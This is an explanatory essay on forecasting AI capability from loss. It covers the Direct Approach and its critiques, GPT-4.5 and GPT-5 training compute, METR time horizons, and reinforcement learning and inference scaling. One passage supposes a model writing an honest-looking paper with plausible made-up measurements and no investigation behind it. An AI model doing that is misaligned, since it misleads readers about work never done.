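Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to infer economic ability from loss without using benchmarks. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, is based on how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's.

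An ideal judge deciding whether a person or the model wrote a text would know each token's probability in human writing (p) and under the model (q). The judge starts with even odds and, after each token, adds ln(p/q) to the log odds that a person wrote the text. If a person did write it, the log odds rise by an average of Σ p ln(p/q) nats per token. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which equals the model's reducible loss, R.

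Suppose the judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1 one way or the other. The logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The judge is right nine times in ten, so the average evidence for the truth at that point is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. The average number of tokens is then

K ≈ 1.76/R

and halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text over which the model can pass as human. People are worse at this than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply K by a "slowdown" factor. Nobody had measured it. They averaged guesses from Epoch AI's staff, whose central 70% ran from about 10 to 290.

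To get from text to economic value, the method assumes that a model is as competent as a human expert if its writing can't be distinguished from the expert's. If a model's scientific papers contained errors that a scientist wouldn't make, an expert could use those errors to tell that a model wrote them. A model that experts can't identify over the length of a paper should therefore be as good at writing papers as a scientist. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go brilliantly in a style that no human would mistake for a person's. Because a model might become useful long before it can mimic people accurately, the method gives an upper limit on the compute needed.

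The result is very sensitive to the fitted constants. Take a slowdown factor of 50 and a paper of 10,000 tokens, and compare the original Chinchilla fit with the later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues:

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute, with the best model size | 0.22 nats | 0.16 nats |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 8 | 11 |
| Tokens a judge 50 times slower needs | 390 | 560 |
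| Operations needed to reach 10,000 tokens | 7 × 10³² | 6 × 10³⁰ |

The two fits describe the same training runs, but their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100. The floor is a more serious problem. A judge 50 times slower than ideal needs 10,000 tokens only if the reducible loss is below 0.009 nats, and the two fitted floors differ by 0.13 nats. If the fitted floor included 0.1 nats of error that transformers can never remove, the slow judge would need at most about 900 tokens on average to identify the model, however much compute went into training.

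*Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) calls the approach elegant but questions several of its assumptions. For example, people who knew they updated slowly could correct for it, and they probably also misread some evidence altogether. The formula can also fail for a model that makes rare but obvious mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's tokens are nonsense and the rest follow the human distribution. Its reducible loss is only 0.01 nats, so by the formula a judge with a slowdown factor of 50 needs about 8,700 tokens to tell its text from a person's. Any reader would notice the nonsense after about 100. The formula misses this because loss measures how well a model predicts human text, while a judge reading the model's text responds to how unlikely a person would be to write it.

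A model that can write convincing papers also may not be able to do research. A real paper reports a measurement that its author knew and that no reader could have deduced from the preceding text. A model whose loss is exactly at the floor would fill in a plausible number, and no judge could tell from the text alone that nobody had done the experiment. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* (TAI is "transformative AI", with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution), Barnett simplifies research to writing high-quality papers and assumes that an honest paper is the product of an honest investigation. That may be true of people, but a text predictor can write a paper that looks honest without investigating anything.

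A reader of the same post points out that the scaling law has no term for data quality. If developers have already used nearly all scientific papers, training on other text could keep lowering the average loss without improving the model's ability in science. Barnett estimated the compute needed with 2022 algorithms at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations, but thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* turns such estimates into dates, but cautions that these dates are not its authors' considered views.

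### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released two models in 2025 that partly test these arguments. The first, GPT-4.5, relied mainly on more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Coveney and Succi treat it as an example of diminishing returns. They report that it was priced at 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and improved at writing and empathy, but not substantially at mathematics or science. They also quote speculation that it had 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

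The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* comes to a different conclusion about GPT-4.5. It uses eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did about as well as that trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, or better. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can be on trend and still be a disappointing use of money if there are cheaper ways to improve. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst at Epoch AI believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

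GPT-5 followed in August. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT had used more than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason before they answer. Around September 2024, when pre-training typically took 100 times as much compute as post-training, new post-training methods appeared. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer using these methods spends $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, still spends $2 million on post-training, and gets the same performance.

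This matters for any forecast of ability based on loss. With a compute exponent of 1/6, cutting pre-training compute tenfold raises reducible loss by about 47%. If GPT-5 was on the same loss curve as GPT-4.5, it may well have predicted ordinary text worse than GPT-4.5 while doing better at coding and search. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because developers of closed frontier models generally don't publish widths or losses, and Epoch AI's compute figures are estimates.

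Those figures also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the 2024 compute went to experiments. GPT-5 was therefore probably not cheap to develop, even though its final training run was.

### Capability trends to 2026

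The main measures of capability have kept rising, even though loss is falling more slowly and developers have shifted away from pre-training. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The index has no natural unit, so a steady rise in it doesn't show whether the underlying abilities are growing steadily or exponentially.

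METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure. Its 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled about every 89 days after the start of 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

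METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the latest figure is only a lower bound. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent AI models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

A 50% horizon can also sound more impressive than it is. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which accompanies Ord's essays, summarises a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

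The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is still far too large for lower loss to explain. Epoch AI notes that most leading models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-5 did too, and algorithms improved threefold each year, its effective compute was up to about 42 times GPT-4's. With an exponent of 1/6, its reducible loss would be a little over half of GPT-4's. By the compounding formula or the Direct Approach, that should roughly double the horizon. METR's horizon estimates rose 61-fold, or about 49-fold with the full correction. The comparison is rough because minutes of human work are not the same as steps or tokens, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the improvement came from something other than lower loss.

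### Reinforcement learning, inference and algorithms

*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu's summary of his group's theory, divides the loss into terms for width, depth and training time. The formula has no term for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of for predicting the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise a model's score while leaving its ordinary loss unchanged or making it worse. Width may still matter indirectly, since a better pre-trained model succeeds more often at the start and so has more successes to learn from.

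Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected gains from post-training that need little extra compute to last little more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

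Capability also depends on inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. In a chart OpenAI published for o1, accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute used per answer. Ord reads this as another case of steep diminishing returns, because each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. But in Sinha's addition task, a little reasoning made a large difference. Models as big as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six steps in a turn without writing out their work, while the reasoning model R1 could execute over 100. Running the same model several times and taking the most common answer helped only slightly.

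Repeated attempts help more when a computer can check which answer is right. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. If problems are spread evenly from impossible (p = 0) to certain (p = 1), the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. This calculation does not use the loss curve. The exponent comes from the mixture of problems and would be the same at any width.

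Better algorithms can reduce loss directly. Ord cites a saving of about threefold per year, which he points out lowers the coefficient without changing the exponent. A plot of capability over time therefore combines the effects of larger models, more efficient training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so we can't recover a width exponent from the trend.

### Where a width exponent is useful evidence

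A width exponent is useful evidence on these questions:

- How much will the loss fall if a developer widens a model and otherwise keeps the same recipe?
- When should a developer add layers or data instead, given the exponents for those too?
- Does interference between overlapping features limit how well a model predicts text?

It is little or no evidence on these:

- When will a model reach a given score on a benchmark? Krajewski and colleagues did better by fitting scores to training compute directly.
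- How long a task can a model finish, and how often does it recover from its mistakes?
- How much will more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning help?
- In what year will AI be able to automate research?
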